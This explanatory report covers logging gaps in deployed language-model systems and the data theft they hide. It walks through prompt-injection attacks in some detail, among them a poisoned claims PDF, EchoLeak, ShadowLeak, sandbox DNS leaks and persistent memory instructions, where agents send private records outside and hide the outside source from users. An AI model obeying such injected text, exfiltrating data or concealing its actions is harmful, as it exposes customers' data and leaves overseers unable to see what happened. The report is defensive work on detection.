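# Logging gaps in deployed language models and the data theft they hide

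## What logs record, and why missing logs hide an attack without being one

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies deploy these models inside other software to answer customers, search internal documents or do small office jobs such as looking up an account and writing to its owner. Most of that work requires access to private data, so anyone who can steer the model may be able to steal the data. Security people call this *exfiltration*, which means moving data out of a system without permission.

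Logs let a system's owners find out afterwards what happened in it. A *log record* is a stored, time-stamped entry for an event, such as a login or a database query. A *logging gap* is a security-relevant event that has no record, or whose record is incomplete, altered, unlinked to the records around it or already deleted. A logging gap affects whether anyone notices a theft and whether investigators can later work out which data was taken, but it is not itself a theft.

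### One request from end to end

Suppose an insurance company's claims staff use an assistant built on a language model. A clerk asks it to find the last three water-damage claims on policy 20417 and email a summary to the loss adjuster. The model produces only text, so it has to make *tool calls*, which are requests for outside software to do something, here to query the claims database and then to send an email. A program called a *harness* sends the model text, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. A model run this way, so that it can take several actions toward completing a task, is called an *agent*. Many harnesses reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The program at the tool's end of the connection is called an MCP server.

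*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request like this into eight stages. The harness receives the clerk's message (stage 1) and requests the list of available tools from the MCP server (stage 2). It sends the message and the tool list to the model (stage 3), which often runs on an outside model provider's machines. Around this point, a search component may add passages from the company's documents. The model returns a plan and a tool call (stage 4). The harness carries out the call and collects the result (stage 5), builds a new prompt that includes it (stage 6), receives the model's final text (stage 7) and shows that text to the clerk (stage 8). The middle stages repeat here because the database query and the email are separate tool calls.

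At most of these steps more than one component could write a record, and the records would differ.

| Step | Components that can write a record | What a record can hold | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk sends the request | Harness | Clerk's account, time, text of the request | Anything the clerk does outside the assistant |
| The harness fetches the tool list | Harness, MCP server | Names and descriptions of the tools | Which tools the model will go on to use |
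| Search adds company documents | Search component, harness | Document identifiers, rank, a fingerprint of each passage | Whether a passage influenced the model |
| The model produces text or a tool call | Model provider, harness | Account, time, amount of text, sometimes the text | At the provider, the clerk's name |
| The harness queries the database | Harness, MCP server, database | The query, the number of rows returned | At the database, the clerk and the reason |
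| The harness sends the email | Harness, MCP server, mail server | Recipient, size, time | At the mail server, the request that led to it |
| The clerk receives the answer | Harness | Time, text of the answer | Tool calls that the answer does not mention |

The items in the right-hand column cause much of the trouble. An assistant often logs in to the database under one account for the whole company, so the database's record of a query shows that account but not the clerk's name. The harness handles the most information about what happened, so it is the natural place to write the log. This also makes it a single point of failure, because one bug there, or one intruder in control of it, can remove the whole record at once. A *second writer* is a component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. The database and the mail server can both do this if someone has switched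 on their logging.

Suppose somebody files a claim with a letter attached, and the letter contains a passage telling the assistant to collect customer records and send them to an outside address. This is *prompt injection*, text placed in material the model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Whenever a clerk's question brings up the letter, the model follows the passage. The database returns 200 rows when the question called for three, and the assistant sends a second email to the outside address. If the harness stores only questions and answers, its log holds a clerk's ordinary question about water damage and a correct summary. The evidence of the theft is in the database's row count and the mail server's list of recipients.

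The kind of logging determines how much of this an investigator can see. *Metadata logging* records who did what and when, without the text of prompts, answers or tool results. *Content logging* records that text, along with the arguments of tool calls. Metadata would be enough to show 200 rows and an unfamiliar recipient. To find the passage in the letter that triggered the query, the investigator needs content logs, or at least the letter's identifier and an unchanged copy of the letter.

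Investigators also need to find all the records of one request together. A *trace* is the set of log records belonging to one request, linked by a shared identifier. Without that identifier, the insurance company has a clerk's question in one system and a large query in another, and can match them only by time. Investigators must then be able to trust the records they find. A *tamper-evident log* serves this purpose because it is built so that later changes or deletions can be detected.

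Zhang and colleagues propose what to record at each stage. For retrieved documents, they would log each passage's identifier, rank and hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), along with where each document came from and how fresh it is. For tool results, they would log the fields, data types and lengths, because an instruction hidden in a yes-or-no field will look wrong by its length alone. They would also log where in the prompt the harness inserted the result, because models tend to give more weight to text near the end. Their position paper bases its case for these records on worked scenarios. Some of the proposed items are detectors, such as a classifier that flags tool results that read like orders instead of data, and these can make kinds of errors that a simple row count can't.

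### Where a missing log belongs in the vocabulary of security

Missing logs are usually not a threat in the technical sense, though people often call them one. The distinction matters in practice because missing logs and threats have different remedies.

In the glossary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiles from its own publications, most definitions of *threat* describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through unauthorised access to information, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. In the insurance case, the threat is the letter-writer's attempt to get at the customer records. The glossary usually defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. In the insurance case, the vulnerability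 is that the assistant follows orders it finds in a claimant's letter and can send email to any address.

*Weakness* is a looser term than vulnerability. MITRE's *About CWE* describes it as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of fault that occur in software and hardware. A *control* is a measure that reduces vulnerability. *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* takes this definition from NIST, which uses the word "countermeasure", and treats the two words as synonyms. Controls include limiting the assistant to approved email addresses, which would prevent the theft, and logging, which detects it.

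By these definitions a logging gap is a weakness in a detective control, but the categories overlap. One definition in the *threat* entry omits the list of harms and includes any circumstance with the potential to affect an organisation badly. That would cover a missing log, but also an understaffed security team. The definitions of vulnerability also differ on whether a logging gap counts. Two NIST publications define it as a condition that enables a threat event to occur. The logging gap in the insurance case doesn't fit that definition, because the records would still be stolen with every log switched on. The more common definition mentions internal controls, which include logging.

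MITRE has listed "Insufficient Logging" as a weakness, *CWE-778*, since 2009. The entry covers products that fail to record a security-critical event or leave out important details when they do. Its only listed consequence is "Hide Activities", which means that investigators have no trail to follow, making the source of an attack difficult or impossible to find. The entry does not list unauthorised access or data loss as consequences.

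One of MITRE's examples that fits data theft particularly well is a command that turns on logging for a cloud storage service, but only for deletions, not reads or writes. A stranger could then copy the entire customer archive without the service logging it, because copying is reading. An administrator who checked would still see that logging was on.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, ranks the problem ninth on its periodic list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. The 2017 list called the category "Insufficient Logging & Monitoring", and OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) renamed it "Security Logging and Monitoring Failures". The 2025 edition calls it "Logging & Alerting Failures". According to the OWASP text in myctrl.tools' *Security Logging and Alerting Failures*, the new word stresses the step that makes someone act on a logged event.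 "Monitoring" could describe a company that records everything and reads it a year later, which "alerting" rules out.

MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* entry lists five faults. Three concern missing information: insufficient logging, the omission of security-relevant information, and a broader class for information lost or left out. The other two concern unsafe log content. In one, a program logs an outsider's text without neutralising it, which can corrupt or forge entries. In the other, the program logs passwords or other sensitive data, which makes the log itself worth stealing.

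OWASP ranks the category ninth based more on judgement than on counts. In its 2025 text, OWASP gives 723 entries for the category in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in named products, and calls this minimal representation. It says the category got its place, for the third time, through a vote in a survey of practitioners. The data are thin because an outside tester can see whether a login page accepts a bad password, but not whether anybody recorded the attempt. Testers often rely on interviews, as OWASP noted in 2021, or ask the defenders whether they noticed the test.

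### Four conditions for detection

For a log to reveal a theft, four things have to go right. Some component must record the event. The record must survive, unaltered and within reach, until somebody needs it. A person or a program must examine it. And whoever examines it must recognise it as a sign of theft. Each condition presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of detection through logs is a product of four conditional probabilities:

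P(detect) = P(recorded) × P(survives, given recorded) × P(examined, given survival) × P(recognised, given examination)

This is the chain rule of probability, which does not assume that the four conditions are independent. The failures that OWASP lists for 2025 can be sorted by which condition they affect. An application that logs successful logins but not failed ones fails the first condition. Logs kept only on the local machine, or without protection against tampering, may fail the second. The third fails if nobody watches the logs. When false alarms bury the real ones, the fourth fails, if the third has not failed already.

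Most thefts can go unnoticed even when no single step in detecting them looks disastrously unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurance company records a malicious query with probability 0.9, the record survives with probability 0.95, someone examines it with probability 0.5, and they recognise the attack with probability 0.6. The chance of noticing the theft is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.26, so roughly three thefts in four go unnoticed.

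The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if someone examines only half the surviving records, detection cannot rise above 0.5 however much the other factors improve. In this example, perfect recording would raise the result from 0.26 to just 0.29, while raising the chance of examination from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.46. These figures illustrate OWASP's case for the word "alerting". Recording is still essential, because if the first factor is zero, the product is zero however much money is spent on analysts or alerting software. Analysts can also make up for poor examination later by searching old records with a better question, but only if the event was recorded.

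A thief who comes back repeatedly gives the defenders more than one chance to detect a theft. If each of five thefts had an independent 0.26 chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be about 0.77. But if all five pass through the same unlogged tool, their chances of detection aren't independent, and the chance of catching any of them is zero. An average such as "we log 90% of events" is therefore not very reassuring, because the missing 10% is rarely random. It tends to be one tool or one type of event, and nothing that passes through it is recorded.

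### What delay costs

*Dwell time* is the time between the start of an attack and its discovery. For a steady theft, the loss is the daily rate multiplied by the dwell time. If an attacker takes 200 customer records a day, the insurance company has lost 1,000 records after 5 days and 18,000 after 90.

If the detection formula gives each day's theft an independent 0.26 chance of detection, discovery takes just under 4 days on average, and the attacker steals about 780 records in that time. If the harness records only one malicious query in twenty, while the attack and the other three factors stay the same, the daily chance of detection falls to about 0.014. The average wait then rises to 70 days, and the expected loss to about 14,000 records.

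Real dwell times vary widely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. It covers breaches of all kinds and doesn't focus on language models. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for cyber-espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers hired under cover. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, averaged 393 days. At the insurance company's 200 records a day, dwell times of 14, 122 and 393 days would mean 2,800, 24,400 and 78,600 records.

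The assumption that data is stolen at a steady rate best fits a thief who copies it slowly. If a thief copies the whole database in the first hour, discovering the theft afterward, however soon, saves no records. Early discovery still lets the company change the stolen passwords and warn customers before anyone uses the data.

After a breach, the company also has to tell regulators and customers what it lost. Mandiant warns that an organisation that cannot prove the scope of an intrusion because of logging gaps may have to assume and disclose the worst case. If the thief took 18,000 of the insurance company's two million customer records, but the database did not log reads, the company may have to notify all two million people.

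### Two objections

A logging gap may also affect how often attacks happen, because attackers choose their targets and may well choose systems that nobody is monitoring. The argument so far covers only whether anyone notices an attack once it happens.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) names two groups of intruders that deliberately target routers, virtual private network devices and similar equipment at the edges of a network. This equipment typically cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time largely to espionage and North Korean worker cases, and describes intruders staying hidden by operating from such equipment. Cloud services offer a similar opportunity, because an intruder who can read an account's settings can see which services keep logs.

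It is harder to say how much of edge devices' appeal to attackers comes from their missing logs. These devices face the internet, and passwords sometimes pass through them unencrypted. Kutscher also estimates that attackers now exploit new flaws an average of seven days before the manufacturer releases a fix. An attacker might choose such a device even if it logged everything. The investigations show that intruders prefer some machines over others, but they don't show that poor logging raises the total number of attacks.

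Still, the objection requires a correction to the formula's first factor, which must be the probability of recording the events an attacker would choose to cause. That probability may be far lower than the share of ordinary events recorded. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year on each of two data stores, one logged as in the example above and the other not logged at all. The logs should reveal two or three of the twenty attempts. If the attackers learn which store is unlogged and all move to it, the logs will reveal none, even though the company's logging has not changed.

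The other objection is that vulnerability databases contain many missing logs, which seems odd if a missing log is only a weakness in a control. The *CWE-778* page in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists 67 vulnerabilities filed under insufficient logging. One, from March 2025, concerns Devolutions Remote Desktop Manager, a program that stores passwords and uses them to connect to other machines. Its autotyping feature let logged-in users enter a stored password without creating the expected log entry. MITRE's own examples include a proxy, a program that filters web traffic, which did not log requests written in a slightly unusual form, so people could reach forbidden pages undetected. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has also had an audit gap. MITRE allows vulnerabilities to be filed under CWE-778 but not under the OWASP category, which it regards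 as an informal grouping rather than a weakness.

This objection is right about the word "vulnerability". If a manufacturer promises that its product keeps a record and a user can make the product skip it, the flaw meets most of NIST's definitions, and the manufacturer owes its customers a fix. But the Devolutions flaw gave users no new access. It let them use a password without leaving a trace, when the software already let them use the same password with logging. To steal anything, a user still needed the access that the password provided, and a company could have stopped the theft by withdrawing that access without changing the log.

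A logging gap does not move data or grant access, so every theft it hides also needs some other fault or a misused permission. But the gap makes the theft less likely to be discovered, lets it go on longer, and may lead the thief to choose that spot. Closing the gap will not stop the letter in the claims file from working, but a company that fixes the assistant and leaves the gap open cannot tell whether the fix came in time.

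### Discovery by other means

A zero in the formula means that the theft will not show up in the logs, but it may still be discovered another way. The bill from the model provider may jump, a customer may complain about a strange email, a researcher may find the records for sale, or the thief may demand money. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, heard of it from an outside party in 34%, and heard of it from the attacker in 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers have to announce themselves to get paid, that last share was 44%.

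Suppose outside discovery has a 0.3 chance of exposing the insurance theft, independently of the logs. The total chance of discovery is then about 0.48 with the logs of the earlier example and 0.3 with none. These other routes therefore help considerably, but each depends on something the defender does not control. A theft shows up in the bill only if it uses many tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. Two hundred customer records might come to 100,000 tokens, which would add fifty cents to the day's bill at an assumed price of five dollars per million. A ransom note comes only from an attacker who wants money, so it would not expose a spy.

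Outside reports can also come very late. OWASP describes a children's health plan whose website operator had no logging or monitoring. An outside party eventually told the health plan that an attacker had accessed and changed thousands of sensitive records on a system that held the records of more than 3.5 million children. The breach could have been running for over seven years, but without logs the reviewers couldn't determine how long it had lasted.

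Mandiant's three percentages cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and then paid Mandiant to investigate, so they exclude any that nobody has noticed. The "found internally" share also includes discoveries made without the help of logs.

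## Which thefts and low-visibility attacks the logs must reveal

Anyone setting up logs for a deployed model first has to decide which attacks the logs must reveal. A list made for an ordinary website is inadequate, because an outsider can steer a model with text alone, and the data often leaves by a route the company approved.

### The poisoned PDF, event by event

The insurance company's claims assistant can search documents, query the customer database and send email. It has what the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He expects the same kind of theft wherever the three occur together.

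Suppose the claimant's letter is a PDF about water damage, with the attacker's instructions hidden in it. The theft then runs as follows:

1. Monday, 09:02. The attacker files a claim on the company's website and attaches the PDF.
2. Monday, 09:05. The search component splits the PDF into passages and adds them to its index.
3. Tuesday, 14:10:00. A clerk asks for the last three water-damage claims on policy 20417 and a summary for the loss adjuster.
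4. Tuesday, 14:10:02. The search component returns five passages. One comes from the PDF and contains the instructions.
5. Tuesday, 14:10:05. The model requests a query covering 200 customers, and the database returns their records.
6. Tuesday, 14:10:12. The model requests an email to the loss adjuster, and the mail server sends it.
7. Tuesday, 14:10:15. The model requests a second email, containing the 200 records, to an outside address. The mail server sends that too.
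8. Tuesday, 14:10:18. The clerk reads a correct summary that mentions only the first email.

The web server's log would hold an upload on Monday and a chat request on Tuesday, both ordinary. The network log would hold connections from the company's own mail server, which sends email all day. The evidence is the passage in step 4, the row count in step 5 and the recipient in step 7.

Willison's three ingredients can therefore also be used to check a logging plan, which has to cover text supplied by outsiders, database reads and outgoing messages. If the plan leaves out the outsiders' text, the company may discover the theft but fail to find the PDF that carried the attack, which will go on working. The record of database reads shows the company whom to warn.

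The outsider's text can also arrive in a payment description. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on an online bank's assistant. The testers sent €0.02 to a target account and put instructions in the payment's description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message (a fraudulent message that imitates a trusted sender).

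The test stole no data, but it shows a limit of monitoring only what leaves the company. The attacker's message went to the bank's customer inside the bank's own app, so a log of outgoing traffic would have contained nothing unusual. The useful records would have been the payment's identifier and the text of the answer. At the insurance company, outsiders can write text in claim forms and email subject lines, so the harness should also record the source of that text.

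### Attacks and the traces they leave

The poisoned PDF is an example of the first attack in this table. Detecting the other six requires different records, so a company that logs only enough to catch the first could miss most of them.

| Attack | What the attacker gets | Path | Record that would show it | Why web-server or network logs may not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through a permitted tool | Customer records, emails, files | The assistant's own email or web access | The passage the model read, the tool call and the recipient, linked to one request | An approved service carries the data |
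| Slow export through legitimate queries | Customer records, a few at a time | Ordinary questions and answers | The customers each user looked up, added up over weeks | Each request is small and goes to the usual address |
| Insider reading files through the assistant | Confidential documents | Document search | User, question, document and access decision | The employee never opens or downloads the file |
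| Instructions that persist in memory | Data from later requests | A saved note that the assistant loads again | The origin of each memory entry and the answers that used it | Saving a note is an internal event, and the theft may come weeks later |
| Theft from the provider's servers | Prompts, connected mailboxes | The provider's web tools, or a break-in at the provider | The provider's outgoing requests, or the use of a planted password | The traffic never crosses the customer's network |
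| Leak from a code sandbox | Files that the model's code can read | Lookups of internet names | Lookup log and storage read log | No web connection succeeds |
| Mass querying to copy a model | The model's abilities | Thousands of accounts | Prompts, timing and payment details compared across accounts | Each account's volume looks ordinary |

### When a trusted service carries the data out

The closest documented case to the poisoned PDF is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public documents in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it read the email along with internal files and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The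 employee's program loaded the image automatically, sending the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

The email included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of an outside source. The image request also went through a Microsoft Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server. A company that logs only the domains its staff visit would have recorded a visit to Microsoft Teams, which many of its employees probably use all day. A log of full web addresses could have contained the stolen text, but someone would still have had to find that entry.

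Copilot's own records would make the attack easier to recognise. They could show that an email from an unknown sender and an internal file were both used in the same answer, and that the answer contained an image address. Reddy and Gujral recommend that companies log prompts, sources and outgoing traffic for investigations. They judge that scanning outgoing traffic for personal data or suspicious links would fail against the complete attack, but that strictly limiting where the program may load images from would succeed. They ran no experiments and based their comparison of defences on published descriptions.

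EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 that June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system, though Willison counted a dozen products where people had already found the same pattern. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Neither score measures how many people an attacker harmed. To check whether attacks had occurred, a customer would need Copilot's records of what it read and wrote, because the customer's own network log might show only Teams traffic.

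### When the data never crosses the customer's network

In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's own program, so the company had a chance of recording it. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a theft that the company would have no chance of recording. Radware tested ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. The testers connected it to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent found an employee's name and address in another message and visited a URL that sent them to the testers' server.

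The agent made the visit from OpenAI's machines, so the customer's web gateway and the monitoring software on the user's laptop had nothing to record. The user saw no sign of the visit on screen. The mailbox still held the poisoned email, and a log of mailbox access might show that the agent read it, but the user had asked the agent to read the mailbox, so that entry would not reveal a theft. Only OpenAI could record the visit, which was the step that made this a theft.

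Even OpenAI could not have found the theft by searching outgoing web addresses for personal details, because the agent encoded the name and address before sending them. A record of the destination would have been a better clue, since the user's question gave the agent no reason to visit that site. Radware, which sells this kind of product, recommends comparing an agent's actions with the user's goal as they happen.

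Radware claims that ShadowLeak succeeded in 100% of repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Like EchoLeak, ShadowLeak was a demonstration, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* does not treat it as evidence of a campaign against real victims.

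Attackers can also steal data from cloud services through traffic that few people think of as a way out. Some agents write short programs and run them in a *sandbox*, a closed-off machine meant to contain any damage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a sandbox through Bedrock, its service for building with AI models, and advertised one mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that programs in the sandbox could still look up internet names through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data written into the names being looked up. BeyondTrust used this method to extract invented customer records and passwords from its own storage account.

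In BeyondTrust's first test, the program's connection appeared to fail, yet the lookup reached the researchers' server. A log of web connections would not have revealed this leak, and a harness that stored the tool's result would have recorded an apparent failure.

The lookups would have been conspicuous to anyone who recorded them. Each lookup in the demonstration carried at most 60 characters of encoded text, or about 45 bytes of data. If a customer record takes 100 bytes, sending 200 of them would need about 445 lookups, all for odd names under the same domain. The storage service could also have a record of the theft if the company had turned on logging for reads.

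BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November but withdrew it. In December it decided to correct the documentation instead, explaining that the sandbox needed DNS to reach its storage service. It closed the route on 15 April 2026, a month after the researchers went public. Customers who believed the original promise of isolation had little reason to log DNS lookups during those seven and a half months.

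Security researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the sandbox leak on accounts they controlled. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports evidence of real theft. Over five months, researchers led by HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses. No legitimate system would use these, so any use meant somebody had seen the prompt. The researchers concluded that data from at least three providers had leaked. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests.

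The customer's log would have shown those prompts going to the intended provider and an answer coming back. The theft became visible only because the bait worked as an alarm, which most private data doesn't do. A cloud account can record the use of a stolen key, but nothing records a thief reading a stolen list of policyholders. The Dragos team reasonably infers that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled them alongside the bait. The team also found resellers who could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging tools, without breaking into anything.

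### Instructions that outlast the document

Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in the next. Suppose the PDF also tells the claims assistant to remember to send a copy of every claim summary to an "audit" address. The company finds and deletes the PDF on Wednesday, but on Thursday the assistant is still sending the copies because the instruction is in its memory. An investigator who examines only Thursday's documents finds nothing wrong.

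Zhang and colleagues would log every change to an assistant's memory, with the entry's name, its author and a hash of its content. They would also tag each answer with the memory entries the model used. The company could then use the tags to find later summaries that the false note could have affected, and the change log to trace the note to the request that created it.

The assistant saved the note while working on a clerk's question, so a harness may well enter the clerk in the author field. The company would then have a precise, unaltered record that names the wrong person. To prevent this, the record should also identify the passages that were in the model's context when it saved the note.

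Researchers at the company that found ShadowLeak later discovered a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT and named it ZombieAgent. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes how attackers could use ChatGPT's memory and its links to outside accounts to steal data and keep their access. OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025. The entry also claims that thefts had already happened, but its summary is labeled "AI generated", so it is weak evidence that anyone used ZombieAgent against a real victim.

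### Small lookups and curious employees

A thief with a clerk's login can steal records by asking ordinary questions, without prompt injection. Suppose he asks the claims assistant about 40 customers a day, of whom 30 have open claims and 10 do not. No question returns more than a few rows, and 40 customers is a normal day's work. Over 250 working days, he collects the records of 2,500 people he had no work reason to look up.

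The web server would log 40 requests a day to the assistant's usual address, the same as for the clerk at the next desk. The database would log small queries under the company's shared account. To detect the theft, the company needs to record which customers each clerk looked up, keep those records long enough to total the lookups, and compare them with the list of open claims.

The wording of prompts can reveal some thefts. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who sends a support agent 10,000 slightly different prompts, each asking it to complete a sentence from a confidential tax audit. Each answer reveals a fragment at most, but the attacker can piece the fragments together. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for runs of nearly identical prompts and for users who repeatedly come close to their daily limit without passing it. But a patient attacker can vary the wording and stay well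 below the limit. The attacker must still receive the records, so the customer identifiers in the results are a more reliable trace than the text of the prompts.

Employees can also use an assistant to read files they would not dare to open themselves. In another scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks and receives material from a restricted file about salaries, because the search component did not check the developer's permissions. Zhang and colleagues would log the user, the question, the document and the decision to allow or refuse access, and watch for unusually broad questions, which pull in as many documents as possible.

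The file server's log is a poor substitute for that record. The search component usually copies documents into its index in advance and answers questions from the copy. The log would show the component reading the salary file on the night it built the index, but it would have no entry for the developer reading the contents through the assistant. Software that detects employees copying files to their laptops would also miss the developer's access, because the developer received only an answer in a chat window.

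If the employee has permission, the log will correctly record the access as "allowed". A personnel officer who asks for a summary of every disciplinary case in the company may be preparing a report or planning to sell the information. The log can show what she read and when, but only someone who knows her work can tell whether she had a legitimate reason.

### Copying a model through ordinary questions

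A competitor can also use paid access to a model to copy its abilities. It asks the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. AI companies routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is over distilling someone else's without permission. The competitor doesn't have to break into anything, and each answer goes to the account that asked for it.

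Suppose 1,000 accounts each make 200 queries a day, and the provider investigates any account that makes more than 1,000. No account triggers an investigation, but together they make 200,000 queries a day, or 16 million in 80 days. If the provider records payment details and the accounts are split evenly across 20 bank cards, it can see that each card is linked to 50 accounts making a combined 10,000 queries a day. Without payment details or some other way to link the accounts, the provider sees only ordinary use from each one.

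Real campaigns may be this large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

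The evidence was the similarity between accounts. Anthropic says the DeepSeek accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A typical prompt in such a campaign might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst. That is harmless by itself, but variations of it would arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

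Accounts that share a payment method and are active at similar times may also belong to an honest business whose employees all start work at nine. To distinguish such a business from an attacker, the provider has to compare what the accounts ask for. Hashes of reworded prompts won't match, so the provider needs the text itself or some measure of similarity between prompts. Zhang and colleagues also suggest measuring how varied the model's answers to each user are, since repetitive probing tends to produce repetitive answers.

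Anthropic presents these campaigns as real attacks, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI, also a competitor, made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

An insider at the provider could copy the model's files directly instead of querying the model. Zhang and colleagues propose logging unusually large downloads from the company's model store and matching them with surges in outgoing traffic. Ordinary network logs are more useful against this kind of theft than against mass querying, because a large model's files are hard to move without a very large transfer.

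## Choosing what to record and keeping logging switched on

No single component holds traces of all seven attacks, so whoever sets up the logging has to decide which components to log and what to record from each. They also have to stop anyone from switching the logging off, as some intruders try to do.

### Six places to make a record

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
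| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the text that comes back, including requests for tool calls | Whether the harness carried out a tool call, and usually the clerk's name | The provider, though some providers let customers switch logging on |
| Harness | User, prompt, search results, tool calls, tool results, answer | What a tool does internally, and any tools the provider runs itself | The team that built the assistant |
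| MCP or other tool server | Tool name, arguments, result | The clerk's question, and often the clerk's name | The company or an outside supplier |
| Data store | Queries, rows and files read | The reason for the query, and often the clerk's name | Database or storage administrators |
| Network | Destination, time and amount of data | Text inside encrypted connections, and traffic from the provider's machines | The network team |
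| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The request behind them, and anything on other machines | The machine's administrators |

The harness is the natural place to start logging, but it captures much less when an agent runs code. Suppose the claims assistant can write and run short programs, and one of them opens 300 claim files. The harness would record one successful tool call, while the operating system could record all 300 files. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends using the operating system's security features to confine each tool to the access it needs. Some of these features can also log the access attempts they block.

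The NSA also recommends a filtering proxy, a program that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses. Its log would not have revealed the theft caused by the poisoned PDF, because the stolen records were sent by email. The insurance company can start with logs from the harness, the database and the mail server, and add logs from the proxy and the operating system once the assistant can browse the web or run programs.

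A second log is useful only if an intruder who controls the harness cannot disable it too. If the harness and the MCP server run on one machine under one account, two logs offer little more protection than one. The database log is a better check, provided the assistant's developers cannot change the log's settings.

Customers of a closed model can see its inputs and outputs, but not what happens in between. Zhang and colleagues argue that "rigorous audit logging is infeasible" as a result. If a model reveals its hidden instructions, for example, an outside investigator cannot reliably trace the leak to a breakdown in its safety training. The researchers want cloud providers to offer a standard way to observe a few essential signals without exposing the model's proprietary internals.

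Their claim is too strong for thefts like the poisoned PDF. The 200 records had to leave through a tool call, and the harness carries out every tool call, so the company can establish what left and where it went without knowing why the model obeyed the PDF. The argument is much more convincing when the provider runs the tools, as in ShadowLeak, where the agent visited the attacker's site from OpenAI's machines. A company buying that kind of agent should first ask whether it will get a record of the sites the agent visits.

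### Metadata, content and the cost of storage

The choice between metadata and content logging depends on the questions that investigators will need to answer.

| Question about the poisoned PDF | Metadata logging | Content logging |
|---|---|---|
| Which clerk's request led to the email? | Yes | Yes |
| How many records did the database return? | Yes | Yes |
| Which customers should the company warn? | Only if the log lists customer identifiers | Yes |
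| Did the clerk ask for 200 records? | No | Yes |
| Which passage contained the instructions? | Narrows it to five passages | Yes |
| Did the answer mention the email to the outside address? | No | Yes |

Content logging can also clear the clerk, whose name is on every record, by showing that the question was an ordinary one.

Hashes can partly replace text in a log. The NSA asks companies to log hashes of tool results where feasible. If the insurance company keeps the PDF and the hash of each passage, it can prove which passage the model read. But nobody can turn a hash back into text, so the hash is of little use if the company has lost the PDF. A hash of the 200 stolen records would also not match a copy found for sale if the thief had sorted the rows differently.

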